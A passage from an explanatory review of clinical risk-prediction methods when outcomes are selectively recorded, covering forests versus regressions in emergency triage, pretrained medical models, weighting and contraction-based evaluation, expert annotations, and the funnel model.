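| Type of stroke | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forest scored almost perfectly on its own training patients every time, but it outperformed the regression on new patients only for ovarian tumours. *Storms prediction* (2008) found the same contrast in weather data. The ROC curve for that study's forest was almost perfect when every tree scored every training case, and much worse when each tree scored only the cases left out of its own sample.

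A forest with near-perfect training scores can still rank new patients well. Barreñada and colleagues also simulated 192 combinations of data and settings, with 200 or 4,000 training patients. The forests' AUROC on new patients was typically 0.025 below the best achievable value, and the shortfall ranged from zero to 0.13. Forests with larger final groups generally ranked patients better. Isolated spikes often did little harm, because few new patients landed exactly on them.

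A random forest can also classify well while its probabilities are badly wrong. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes a simulated forest that made as few yes-or-no errors as any method could, yet gave "catastrophically poor probability estimates". To get yes-or-no answers right, a forest only has to place each patient on the correct side of one threshold. In triage, nearly everyone's risk of death is far below 50%, so the useful information is in the differences between small probabilities.

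The two methods also differ on patients unlike any in the training data. If a forest's highest split on heart rate is at 140 beats per minute, it treats 145 and 190 alike. *Plug-and-play use of tree-based methods* shows this in simulations. It also shows that within the range of the data, forests learn risk curves that rise and fall in steps, even when the sample is large and the true risk rises steadily. In its example of side effects from radiotherapy, a tiny increase in dose could appear to lower the risk.

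A regression extends its curve beyond the data, which can make its predictions better or worse. The Boston models included squared measurements, so a reading five standard deviations from average contributes 25 times as much through the squared term as a reading one standard deviation away. If the true risk levels off, the regression will overestimate it.

### A possible explanation for the Boston forest

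Sadhuka and colleagues did not test why their forest did worse than the regression, so any explanation based on these mechanisms is an inference. The most plausible is noise from small final groups. Barreñada and colleagues point out that common software packages set a very low minimum group size by default. If the Boston forest used such a setting, with weak inputs and a death rate of about 2%, it could have ranked patients poorly for both death and intensive care without reversing either ranking. The forest also came last in Sadhuka and colleagues' simulation, where it was trained and scored on the same outcome.

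The size of the gap counts against this explanation. The deficit of 0.12 is close to the largest in Barreñada and colleagues' simulations, even though some of those had only 200 training patients and Boston had thousands of deaths. But the inputs in those simulations were strong enough for an AUROC of at least 0.75, and noise does more damage when inputs are weaker. Barreñada and colleagues' three real datasets fit this pattern. The minimum group size that gave the best predicted probabilities was 8 patients for ovarian tumours and 591 for strokes, which were the hardest to predict.

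The training scores also suggest that when Sadhuka and colleagues say the forest "performs well in-distribution", they may mean on the patients it had learned from. Almost any forest with small final groups would have done well on those patients. If they used held-out patients instead, the remark is evidence that the forest had learned to predict its training target.

Flat predictions beyond the range of the training data are a less likely cause, because most patients who went home probably had unremarkable vital signs, which are also common among admitted patients. A researcher could test the noise explanation by retraining the forest with final groups of several hundred patients and scoring death and intensive care separately. If both AUROCs rose to about the regression's level, the original settings were the cause.

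### When better models stay better

In a large body of tests on images, models' performance on the training population predicted their performance elsewhere well, contrary to what underspecification suggests. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and compared each one's accuracy on held-out images from its training population with its accuracy on images from a different source. They plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left.

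Models that were more accurate on the original test were also more accurate on new images, and the relationship was almost exactly a straight line. For 1,060 models that sorted small photographs into ten categories, differences in accuracy on the original test explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected one. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Accuracy was usually lower on the new images. For each dataset, neural networks and older methods lay on the same line, and changing a model's settings or giving it more training data moved it along that line.

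One exception is the paper's medical example, detecting breast cancer in images of tissue. The new images came from a hospital outside the training data, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each design over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to the small photographs also broke the pattern.

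In all these tests, the label kept its meaning, as when a ship photographed in fog is still labeled a ship. In triage, the outcome itself can change, and a patient who dies may never have gone to intensive care. The angle formula suggests when models' results on two outcomes should still lie on a straight line. On the probit scale, an AUROC becomes d cos θ/√2. If models differ only in errors at right angles to the best scores for both death and intensive care, the cosines for the two outcomes shrink by the same factor, so the transformed AUROCs lie on a straight line. When both outcomes are equally predictable, the slope of that line is the cosine of the angle between the two best scores.

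With the 60° angle used above, the slope is 0.5, so raising the death AUROC from 0.75 to 0.85 would raise the intensive-care AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.70. If the angle were above 90°, every improvement in predicting death would make the intensive-care ranking worse. Models fall off the line when their errors correlate, positively or negatively, with the second outcome, which can happen when they learn in different ways.

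Hospital records also differ from photographs in that the relation between inputs and outcome often changes from place to place, as the different admission rates for patients at the same triage level suggest. If the change raises every patient's chance of admission but keeps their order, a model that ranked patients well will still do so. But if one hospital admits mainly by age and another by vital signs, two models that are equally accurate at the first can differ in accuracy at the second. Even within one hospital, the better method can depend on the outcome. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, the differences between forests and regressions were small, and neither method was consistently better.

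### Pretrained models asked about several outcomes

With pretraining, a developer trains a model on a large collection of records before choosing which outcome to predict. Researchers call a prediction "zero-shot" if the model had no labelled examples prepared for that task.

In *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) turned the Boston hospital's records into timelines of coded events, such as admissions, drugs and test results. They trained a model called ETHOS to predict the next event. To estimate the risk of an outcome, they had ETHOS generate at least 100 possible continuations of a patient's timeline and counted how many contained that outcome. They could therefore use the same continuations to estimate the risks of death, intensive care and a long stay.

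For one patient, the code for inserting a breathing tube raised the estimated risk of intensive care to nearly 1 but did not raise the estimated risk of death. The next procedure code raised the estimated risk of death to about 0.25. A forest trained on deaths gives only one score, so it can't separate the two risks.

ETHOS had higher AUROCs than gradient-boosted trees for death, intensive care and prolonged stays, and did better than the other methods on all three of Xie and colleagues' tasks. "Zero-shot" has a narrow meaning here. The tests used new patients, but ETHOS had already been trained on the same kinds of outcomes, because its training data included about 90% of the hospital's timelines, which recorded who was admitted, who went to intensive care and who died.

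In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, that had already been adapted to answer structured questions. They trained it further on clinical notes from the Boston hospital, then gave it each patient's record and a question, such as whether the visit would end in admission. They compared the resulting model, also called MedJev, with Qwen3.5-9B itself, the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, and gradient-boosted trees trained on up to 1,000 labelled patients per outcome.

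| Outcome | MedJev | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-2B | Trees trained on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.809 |
| Admission, predicted after two hours | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.686 | 0.824 |
| Stay longer than seven days | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.421 | 0.719 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.501 | 0.684 |

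MedJev did best at predicting death, which depends heavily on how ill a patient is. It trailed the trees most on admission, which also depends on local habits that a general model has little chance to learn. The trees also had few deaths to learn from, only about 22 per 1,000 patients at a death rate of 2.2%, which probably contributed to the pattern. MedJev's lead on death was uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.054).

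With 1,000 labels, the trees predicted admission at triage with an AUROC of 0.809. This is close to the roughly 0.82 that Xie and colleagues reached with gradient boosting and several hundred thousand visits, although the two studies define admission differently. A hospital can collect 1,000 admission labels in days, so it has little reason to rely on a zero-shot model to predict admission.

A model asked about the right outcome may still rank patients poorly. Qwen3.5-2B ranked patients fairly well for death but worse than chance for long stays. Another general model, Pythia-2.8B, did better than Qwen3.5-2B on death (0.764) but no better than chance on admission at triage (0.490), so choosing between the two by their results on death would have meant using the worse one for admission.

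MedJev also overestimated the risk of death, predicting 31% on average when 2.6% of patients died. Rescaling its predictions with 50 labelled patients cut the expected calibration error from 0.286 to about 0.03 and left the ranking of patients unchanged.

In *PEDSFM* (2026), Chanci, Abed and colleagues trained a model, PedsFM, on 65,228 hospital stays of children who had spent time in intensive care. Its zero-shot AUROC for death within seven days of admission was 0.868, compared with 0.952 for gradient-boosted trees trained on that outcome. For starting drugs that raise blood pressure, the AUROCs were 0.814 and 0.949. On four tasks of predicting whether a blood test would be abnormal, PedsFM scored higher than the trees, with AUROCs from 0.877 to 0.988.

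The way PedsFM produced its answers may explain much of this difference. For blood tests, it gave a probability directly. For death and blood-pressure drugs, Chanci and colleagues generated 20 futures per child and counted how many included the event. A child with a 4% risk of death has a 44% chance of surviving in all 20 futures, and then gets the same score as a child with almost no risk. A logistic regression fitted to the model's internal representation of each child predicted both outcomes about as well as the trees did. The representation therefore contained relevant information that counting events in 20 futures missed, but using it required labelled examples of each outcome.

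ETHOS, MedJev and PedsFM produce a new score for each outcome, so none of these three studies tests what happened to the Boston forest, whose death score was evaluated against a different outcome. A comparable test would measure how well MedJev's predicted risk of death ranks patients by their likelihood of admission. Pretraining helps with a new outcome if someone prompts the model for that outcome or fits a new model to its representations. It helps much less once the model has been trained further on one set of labels. The ECG models described earlier had also been pretrained on large collections, but after further training on catheterised patients, they still ranked untested patients worse than chance.

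Models like ETHOS also learn from the outcomes that hospitals record. If a patient would die after being wrongly sent home, the simulated futures may contain a discharge and no further events. The share of futures with a death in hospital therefore estimates the chance that the patient is admitted and then dies. A regression estimates the same chance when researchers count patients sent home as survivors.

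## Measuring performance where outcomes are missing

Researchers can score a model only on recorded outcomes. In the Boston data, what they can check depends on the outcome and the patients.

| Patients | Death in hospital | Intensive care | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Recorded | Recorded | Mostly recorded |
| Sent home | Unknown | Never happened | Mostly recorded |

### One score for each outcome and group

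Averaging over several outcomes can hide a failure, as the Boston forest's single figure of 0.535 may do, and so can pooling patients. A score of 1 for every admitted patient and 0 for everyone else would have an AUROC of 0.78 for intensive care across all the Boston visits, because 56% of the visits without intensive care ended with the patient going home. Among admitted patients, its AUROC would be 0.5. A model that had learned only who gets admitted could therefore look like a useful predictor of intensive care unless it was scored on admitted patients alone.

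Scoring each group separately requires enough events in each one. With 25 deaths, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a result of 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

When the outcome is missing, later events can provide a partial check, as cardiac events did for the untested patients in the ECG study. A hospital could take a model that predicts death and score it on deaths within 30 days among patients sent home. A low AUROC might mean that the model fails on these patients, or only that deaths at home have different causes from deaths in hospital. Scoring the model on 30-day deaths among admitted patients too would help distinguish these explanations. If the AUROC were 0.75 for admitted patients and 0.55 for those sent home, the switch from the training outcome to 30-day death could not by itself explain the gap, although a narrower range of risks among the patients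 sent home might.

### Weighting the recorded outcomes

A second approach uses the recorded outcomes in place of the missing ones. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model with exactly correct probabilities and a true AUROC of 0.84. They hid some of the outcomes according to different rules and scored the model on the rest.

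| Whose outcomes are recorded more often | AUROC on recorded outcomes | AUROC after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Patients with a risk near 50% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Patients with a very high or very low risk | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Patients without the outcome | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Patients with the outcome | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second and third rows, whether a patient's outcome is recorded depends on the model's inputs. The AUROC is wrong because the recorded patients are unusually hard or easy to rank, but the model correctly appears well calibrated. In the last two rows, recording depends on the outcome. The AUROC is right, but the model seems to predict risks that are too high or too low. A hospital's admission decisions probably distort both measures, because doctors respond to both vital signs and other signs of how the patient will fare.

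The weights resemble those in the ECG simulation, except that each patient with a recorded outcome also represents themselves, so a patient with a one-in-four chance of having an outcome recorded counts four times. For the AUROC, Corbin and colleagues built the whole ROC curve from weighted patients. Their weights worked in every row because they had written the recording rules and knew each patient's chance exactly. A hospital has to estimate those chances from its records.

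### Carrying an evaluation to another hospital

Patients at a new hospital may also differ from those at the hospital that supplied the outcomes. Ulichney and Coston estimate a model's average loss at the new hospital by combining two weights, one for the missing outcomes and one for the difference in patients. The loss can be any measure of how wrong one prediction is, such as the gap between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 or 0).

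In an invented example, the first hospital has 800 young patients and 200 old ones. Doctors there give half of the young patients and a fifth of the old ones the test that reveals the outcome. At the second hospital, half of the patients are old. The model's average error is 0.10 for young patients and 0.30 for old ones, so its true average error at the second hospital is 0.20.

| | Young | Old |
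|---|---|---|
| Patients with a recorded outcome | 400 | 40 |
| Weight for patient mix | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Weight for label observation | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| Both weights multiplied | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Weighted number of patients | 500 | 500 |

The plain average over the 440 recorded outcomes is 0.12. Weighting only for patient mix gives 0.16, and weighting only for label observation gives 0.14. Weighting for both gives the correct 0.20.

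The example also shows a weakness, since half of the estimate comes from 40 old patients. Ulichney and Coston therefore also fit a model that predicts the loss from a patient's characteristics. They apply it to everyone at the new hospital and use the weights only to correct its errors. The remaining bias depends on the error in the loss model multiplied by the error in the weights, so if each is off by about 10%, the result is off by about 1%.

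The method rests on four assumptions.

1. Selection on observables holds at the first hospital: no unrecorded cue links a patient's outcome to whether doctors revealed it.
2. Patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals.
3. Every kind of patient at the first hospital had some chance of a recorded outcome.
4. No kind of patient at the new hospital is extremely rare or absent at the first.

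Researchers can't test the second assumption with the available data either. It also requires the outcome to be the same at both hospitals, so the method can't estimate how well a score trained on deaths would predict intensive care.

Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained models at one hospital with a typical mix of patients and evaluated them for three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. First they used real patients but simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the right answer. They made older patients' outcomes increasingly likely to be missing. Their estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. In typical error, however, a method that corrected only for patient mix did about as well at one hospital, and a method that corrected only for missing labels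 did about as well at another. At the third, the estimates were too uncertain to show which method was best.

The researchers then used real outcomes: abnormal results on three blood tests related to the heart or muscles, and low blood oxygen. A patient had a label only if a doctor had ordered the test. Correcting for missing labels alone gave a much lower error estimate than the new estimator did for one of the heart tests at two hospitals, and for low oxygen at one. The choice of correction can therefore change how a hospital judges a model, but nobody can tell which estimate was right because the results of tests that doctors didn't order are unknown.

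### When doctors act on something unrecorded

The first assumption is the most likely to fail. Among the earlier 1,000 patients with identical records, some of whom looked clammy, the death rate was 5.8% for the 340 whom doctors admitted but would have been 2.8% for the whole group. Suppose a model predicts 5.8% for all 1,000. As in the ECG simulation, patients with identical records get the same weight, so the weighted death rate among those admitted is still 5.8%. The model therefore appears perfectly calibrated in the corrected evaluation, even though its prediction is about twice the true risk.

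Modeling the loss doesn't help, because the model learns from the same admitted patients and repeats the mistake for everyone else. In Ulichney and Coston's stress tests, a hidden variable that affected both the outcome and whether it was recorded biased every estimator they tried. Theirs was among the least biased when the hidden variable's influence was mild or moderate, but all the estimators eventually degraded as that influence grew.

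*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers. The data give an exact answer under conditions like the first and third assumptions above, but only a range if a judge or doctor sees information that is not in the record.

Researchers can narrow that range by making assumptions about the missing outcomes. A researcher might judge that patients sent home were at least a fifth as likely to die as admitted patients with the same record, and at most equally likely. For the 1,000 patients above, that puts the overall death rate between 2.7% and 5.8%. The true rate, 2.8%, is barely inside this range, and would have been outside it if the researcher had set the lower limit at half the risk instead of a fifth. Reporting the result under several such limits at least shows readers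 how much it depends on the choice of limits.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes, even when unrecorded cues guided each decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that a person whose outcome is missing might have had a recorded one if somebody else had made the decision. This is most useful when cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers, because the groups they see are then alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded.

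*The Selective Labels Problem* turned this into contraction, a way to evaluate a model. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their hearing. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss theirs.

1. Rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the model's predicted risk.
2. Remove the 20 with the highest risk, which leaves 70, the number that the strict judge released.
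3. Count the missed hearings among those 70. If 10 of the 20 removed defendants missed their hearing, 8 remain.

At the same release rate, the model's selection leads to 8 missed hearings per 100 defendants, compared with 12 for the strict judge's. All 70 people were in fact released, so their outcomes are known.

The result applies when the model can only veto a lenient judge's releases. A model working alone might also release people whom the lenient judge jailed. Suppose it would release 50 of the 100 people, and the lenient judge released 45 of those 50, of whom 4 missed their hearings. The judge jailed the other 5, so we don't know whether they would have missed theirs, and the model's total could be anywhere from 4 to 9 missed hearings.

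D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* how a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues uses both judges to narrow such a range. Suppose the model would release 50 people in the strict judge's group, and that judge released 44 of them, of whom 43 came to court. Since the two groups are alike, at least 43 of the model's 50 would come to court and at least 4 would not. The number who would miss court is therefore between 4 and 7, apart from sampling error.

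In an emergency department, the doctor who orders the most tests corresponds to the lenient judge, because a test reveals the outcome. Researchers would drop the tests on that doctor's lowest-risk patients until the number of tests matched that of a colleague who orders fewer, then compare how many diagnoses each set of tests found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used similar natural variation when they compared hospital shifts.

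The method requires doctors to see similar patients, so it can fail if the most experienced doctors see the sickest ones. It can't evaluate testing rates above that of the doctor who tests most, and if that doctor saw few patients, the estimate will be noisy. It also provides no information about patients on whom every doctor agrees, the cases that De-Arteaga and colleagues set out to address.

D'Amour notes that the newer method assumes a person's outcome depends only on the decision made about that person, not on how it was made or on decisions about others. Hospital admissions may violate this assumption, because a doctor who admits more readily may also treat patients differently, and when a hospital is full, admitting one patient can delay another's admission.

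Contraction produces a rate of missed hearings, or of diagnoses, at a given number of decisions, rather than an AUROC. For a hospital with a fixed number of tests or beds, that rate may be more useful than an AUROC.

### Creating the randomness on purpose

Using a model can leave the outcomes needed to check it unobserved. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict abnormal results in blood tests for sodium, troponin I, and the share of the blood made up of red cells. The models were meant to alert doctors when a result was so predictable that the test was probably wasteful.

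If doctors follow the alerts, the tests with the most predictable results disappear from the data. The model is then scored only on the hard cases, so it appears to get worse because it is working. In simulations using real test results from 2020, the apparent AUROC was up to 20% below the true one. Corbin and colleagues thought a drop that large could lead a hospital to scrap a successful tool.

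Their remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random. Suppose 2,000 orders qualify for an alert and the software withholds 5% of them. About 100 tests then go ahead without an alert, and each result counts 20 times. The researchers ignore the results of tests ordered despite an alert, because the doctor may have had a reason that isn't in the record. The weighted AUROC matched the true AUROC for all three models, although it became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank.

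Testing patients at random solves the problem of hidden cues, since the doctor's judgement no longer affects which results count, but some patients get unnecessary blood tests. A hospital could hardly admit people at random to learn whether they would have died there, but it could offer a random sample of the patients it sends home a cheap follow-up test or a phone call.

### Asking experts about outcomes nobody can observe

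The cardiac-arrest patients mentioned earlier have missing outcomes because their life support ended before they could recover, and neither a lenient doctor nor a longer study can supply those outcomes. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues studied 2,497 adults who were unresponsive after resuscitation at one US medical centre. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive and 342 did not recover.

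No one could know how the other 1,429 patients would have fared with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 and the remaining 562 had suffered organ failure or another arrest. For an earlier study, three to five experts had read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from "no chance" to "more likely than not", and most of their answers were 1% or lower.

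Shen and colleagues scored each model on known outcomes using the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so lower is better. For unknowable outcomes, they measured the average gap between each model's probability and the experts' average estimate.

| Neural network | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, unknowable outcomes |
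|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on experts' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models are interchangeable by AUROC, but for a typical patient whose outcome cannot be known, the first model's estimate differed from the experts' by about 40 percentage points and the third model's by about 5. Families and doctors deciding whether to continue life support would get very different advice depending on the model.

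The last column doesn't show that the third model is the best. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so giving each of them a 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than the second and third models' scores. The third model lowered nearly everyone's probability, including that of patients who recovered. The experts mostly gave very low estimates for patients with unknowable outcomes, so giving each of those patients a 1% chance would probably also match the experts closely.

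The experts may also be wrong. They may share the pessimism that led their colleagues to withdraw treatment, and a model whose predictions match theirs would then reproduce that pessimism. But the experts read a summary of the whole case, while the models had only a few basic facts, such as age, heart rhythm and early reflexes, so part of the gap probably reflects real signs of a poor outlook. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as a measure of agreement with expert opinion and present the trade-off between the two columns as a choice for hospitals to make openly.

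### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

A model may predict a particular outcome that it should *not* be predicting. For example, a sepsis model might mainly predict whether a doctor has already ordered cultures. In psychology, a depression questionnaire has discriminant validity if it measures depression better than it measures something related, such as anxiety. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this criterion into a statistical test for models.

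1. Choose the intended outcome and the unwanted one.
2. On part of the data, convert the model's score into a probability of each outcome, using a separate logistic curve for each.
3. On the rest, calculate each person's loss for both outcomes.
4. Test whether the loss is systematically larger for the unwanted outcome.

The test's null hypothesis is that the model predicts the unwanted outcome at least as well as the intended one. A model passes only if the data are strong evidence against this. Failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the test ranks each person's losses and checks whether the unwanted outcome tends to have the largest loss.

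Coston trained a model on US law students to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median, using admission test scores and college grades. Its AUROC was 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.76 for passing the bar exam, 0.50 for gender and 0.89 for whether a student was white. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race. A second model, trained to hide race, failed too, although it would have passed without the conversion in step 2.

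The test is flawed because it can make race look much better predicted than grades even when a score contains no information about either. This matters here because 93% of the students were white. Step 2 would turn an uninformative score into a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades for every student. The average log loss, a standard measure based on the probability given to what actually happened, would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, where lower is better.

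Coston reports that race was the best predicted of four outcomes for 91% of students. A useless score would give about 93% if slightly fewer than 93% of students passed the bar, as the published figures suggest. The second model's failure is therefore weak evidence that it still encodes race. The first model's AUROC of 0.89 is better evidence because AUROC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is.

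Coston's other example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its AUROC was 0.70 for rearrest within two years, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. It failed the test for age and narrowly failed it for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, so the result for age may partly reflect the difference between how common rearrest was and how common being under 25 was.

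Triage outcomes also differ in frequency. Predicting the average risk for every patient would give a log loss of about 0.10 for an outcome that affects 2% of patients, such as death among those admitted, and 0.25 for one that affects 7%, such as intensive care across all visits. Anyone using the test on triage models should first divide each loss by the loss of this constant prediction for the same outcome, or compare the two AUROCs in the same patients with a confidence interval for the difference.

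## Training methods that account for hidden outcomes

Researchers can use weights, differences between doctors, and experts' estimates to train a model as well as evaluate one. The funnel model of Sadhuka and colleagues uses the doctor's decision, which is available for every visit. It assumes that doctors send home the patients who seem least likely to die, so it treats the decision as evidence about an outcome that nobody could record.

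### A hidden cue and two thresholds

The funnel model combines a patient's recorded inputs into an average risk of death, φ, with the same formula as a logistic regression. Patients with identical records then differ in a cue that the doctor notices but nobody writes down, such as slurred speech. The model represents this cue as a number s from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for patients who would survive and δ for those who would die. The doctor combines the record and the cue by Bayes' rule:

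log-odds of the doctor's estimate = log-odds of φ + δs − δ²/2

If δ is zero, the cue carries no information and the doctor's estimate equals φ. A larger δ means doctors know more than the record contains. Pierson, one of the team, used the same distribution in earlier work on policing.

The emergency doctor compares the estimate with one threshold for admission and a higher one for intensive care. If the patient goes to a ward, her age is added to the record, and a ward doctor makes a new estimate and compares it with the intensive-care threshold.

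Researchers fit the model by looking for weights, thresholds and values of δ that make the probability of the recorded data high. This probability is called the likelihood, and each visit contributes the product of the terms in its row to it.

| Pathway | Visits | Decision terms | Outcome term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home | 222,071 | Chance that the emergency estimate is below the admission threshold | None |
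| Ward only | 174,435 | Chance that the emergency estimate is between the thresholds × chance that the ward estimate is below the intensive-care threshold | Death rate expected below that threshold |
| Ward, then intensive care | 8,368 | Chance that the emergency estimate is between the thresholds × chance that the ward estimate is above the intensive-care threshold | Death rate expected above that threshold |
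| Straight to intensive care | 20,213 | Chance that the emergency estimate is above the intensive-care threshold | Death rate expected above that threshold |

For a patient who survived, the outcome term is one minus the death rate.

### What one discharge adds

Suppose a young woman with a headache and normal vital signs goes home. This example uses the admission threshold of 0.43% that the model estimated for women and an illustrative δ of 1.

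| | If φ is 0.2% | If φ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the doctor sends her home | 90% | 36% |
| Risk of death among women like her who go home | 0.14% | 0.25% |

If women with her record have an average risk of 0.2%, her discharge is 2.5 times as probable as it would be if their average risk were 1%. One visit barely changes the fit, but if ten similar women are all discharged, their visits favour the lower risk by about 9,000 to 1. The second row is the model's estimate for the unrecorded outcome. This estimate is lower than φ because the doctor presumably saw nothing worrying.

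A regression trained on recorded deaths would leave out all ten women, while one that counted them as survivors would treat each woman's survival as certain, however ill she looked in her records.

### Recovering the true weights

In their simulation, Sadhuka and colleagues knew the weights that had generated the patients' risks. They compared each method's estimates with the true values, averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets.

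| Model | Average error, intercept | Average error, weights |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on intensive-care admission | 2.45 | 1.33 |
| Regression on death, hidden outcomes counted as survival | 1.74 | 0.51 |
| Regression on death, where recorded | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Funnel model | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The true weights had a typical size of about 0.8, so an error of 0.06 is small and one of 0.21 is noticeable. The intercept sets the general level of risk. An intercept error of 0.69 doubles or halves everyone's predicted odds of death, while an error of 0.16 changes them by about 17%. Intercept errors change the predicted probabilities but not the order of patients, which errors in the weights can also change.

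The simulation favoured the funnel model by following its formulas and even drawing the weights from the normal distribution that the model uses as its starting assumption.

The size of the bias that the model corrected is also unclear, because the paper describes two different ways of hiding outcomes. In the simulation, the ward doctor's estimate depends on the patient's updated record and a fresh random cue unrelated to the emergency doctor's. So if the researchers hid only the outcomes of patients sent home, the admitted patients' deaths would be typical for their records. An ordinary regression would then find the right weights given enough patients, and its error of 0.21 would come from limited data. If they hid the outcomes of everyone outside intensive care, the regression would be biased however many patients it had.

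The missing link between the two doctors' cues matters more for real patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical records, doctors admitted most of those who looked clammy, and 5.8% of the admitted patients died. The formulas would treat that death rate as typical of all 1,000 patients, whose true risk was 2.8%. Only the decisions to send 660 of them home would lower the estimate.

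### When doctors admit patients for other reasons

The decision terms are informative only if doctors admit patients because of their risk of death. Suppose 1,000 patients with suspected appendicitis each have a true 0.1% risk of death. Doctors admit 950 of them to a ward for possible surgery, and one dies. With the thresholds for women and δ = 1, the model gives a patient with a 0.1% risk only a 2.5% chance of admission, so 950 admissions would be nearly impossible. At a 1% risk, the chance of admission is 64%.

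The single death is about 200 times more likely under the correct risk than under the wrong one, but the decisions are more likely under the wrong one by a factor with about 1,300 digits. A real fit could also adjust the thresholds and δ, but that would probably spread the error to other patients. The appendicitis patients would then rank above patients with a true risk of 0.5% whom doctors usually treat at home. The funnel model therefore ranks patients partly by admission, which may be why it barely beat the regression trained on intensive care in Boston.

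The fitted weights may reflect this problem. An increase of one standard deviation in age raised the estimated odds of death by only 26% for men and 11% for women, although age was among the most important inputs in Xie and colleagues' forests for all three outcomes. Age enters the funnel model only after admission, so its weight has to fit both deaths and transfers to intensive care. A single weight can't represent both patterns if older patients die more often but doctors transfer them less readily than their risk alone would suggest, as may be the case.

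Sadhuka and colleagues checked that the model reproduces the overall rates of admission and death, but this is a weak test because a model with adjustable thresholds can match those rates even if doctors act on something other than what it assumes. Comparing the rates within each chief complaint would test this better. If doctors admitted patients with abdominal pain more often than the model predicted, and fewer of those patients died than predicted, the model's assumption about what doctors act on would be wrong for patients with that complaint.

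The funnel model also assumes that doctors estimate risk correctly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors systematically misjudged who needed testing for heart disease. If emergency doctors similarly misjudge a group of patients and send them home, the model will treat the discharges as evidence of low risk. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) describes the same danger when researchers fill in missing labels by assuming that past decisions were right. The resulting predictions can repeat old errors and become self-fulfilling.

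### Adding facts from outside the record

*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) presents a model that allows for other influences on doctors' decisions. In the model, the chance of a test depends on the patient's risk, part of which is hidden, and on separate adjustments for characteristics such as age. Many combinations of risks and adjustments can fit the same data, so the model also uses two kinds of outside knowledge.

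- A **prevalence constraint** fixes how common the disease is in the whole population.
- An **expertise constraint** says that certain characteristics affect testing only through risk. A woman's height, for example, should not affect whether she has a mammogram once her risk of cancer is taken into account.

The funnel model in effect applies the expertise constraint to every input.

Balachandar and colleagues tested their model on 54,746 women in the UK Biobank, a large health study, who were 45 or younger at the start of a ten-year period. Over those ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested a rate of 2% for all the women, which implies about 1% for those without a mammogram.

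Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. A model trained only on tested women predicted that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts established evidence. Weighting the tested women by the inverse of their chance of being tested did not remove this false pattern, but the prevalence constraint did.

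A constraint on one overall rate can change the ranking as well as the probabilities, because the share of women tested varied with age. Lowering the estimated risk of untested women lowers the estimates most at the ages where the largest share of women went untested.

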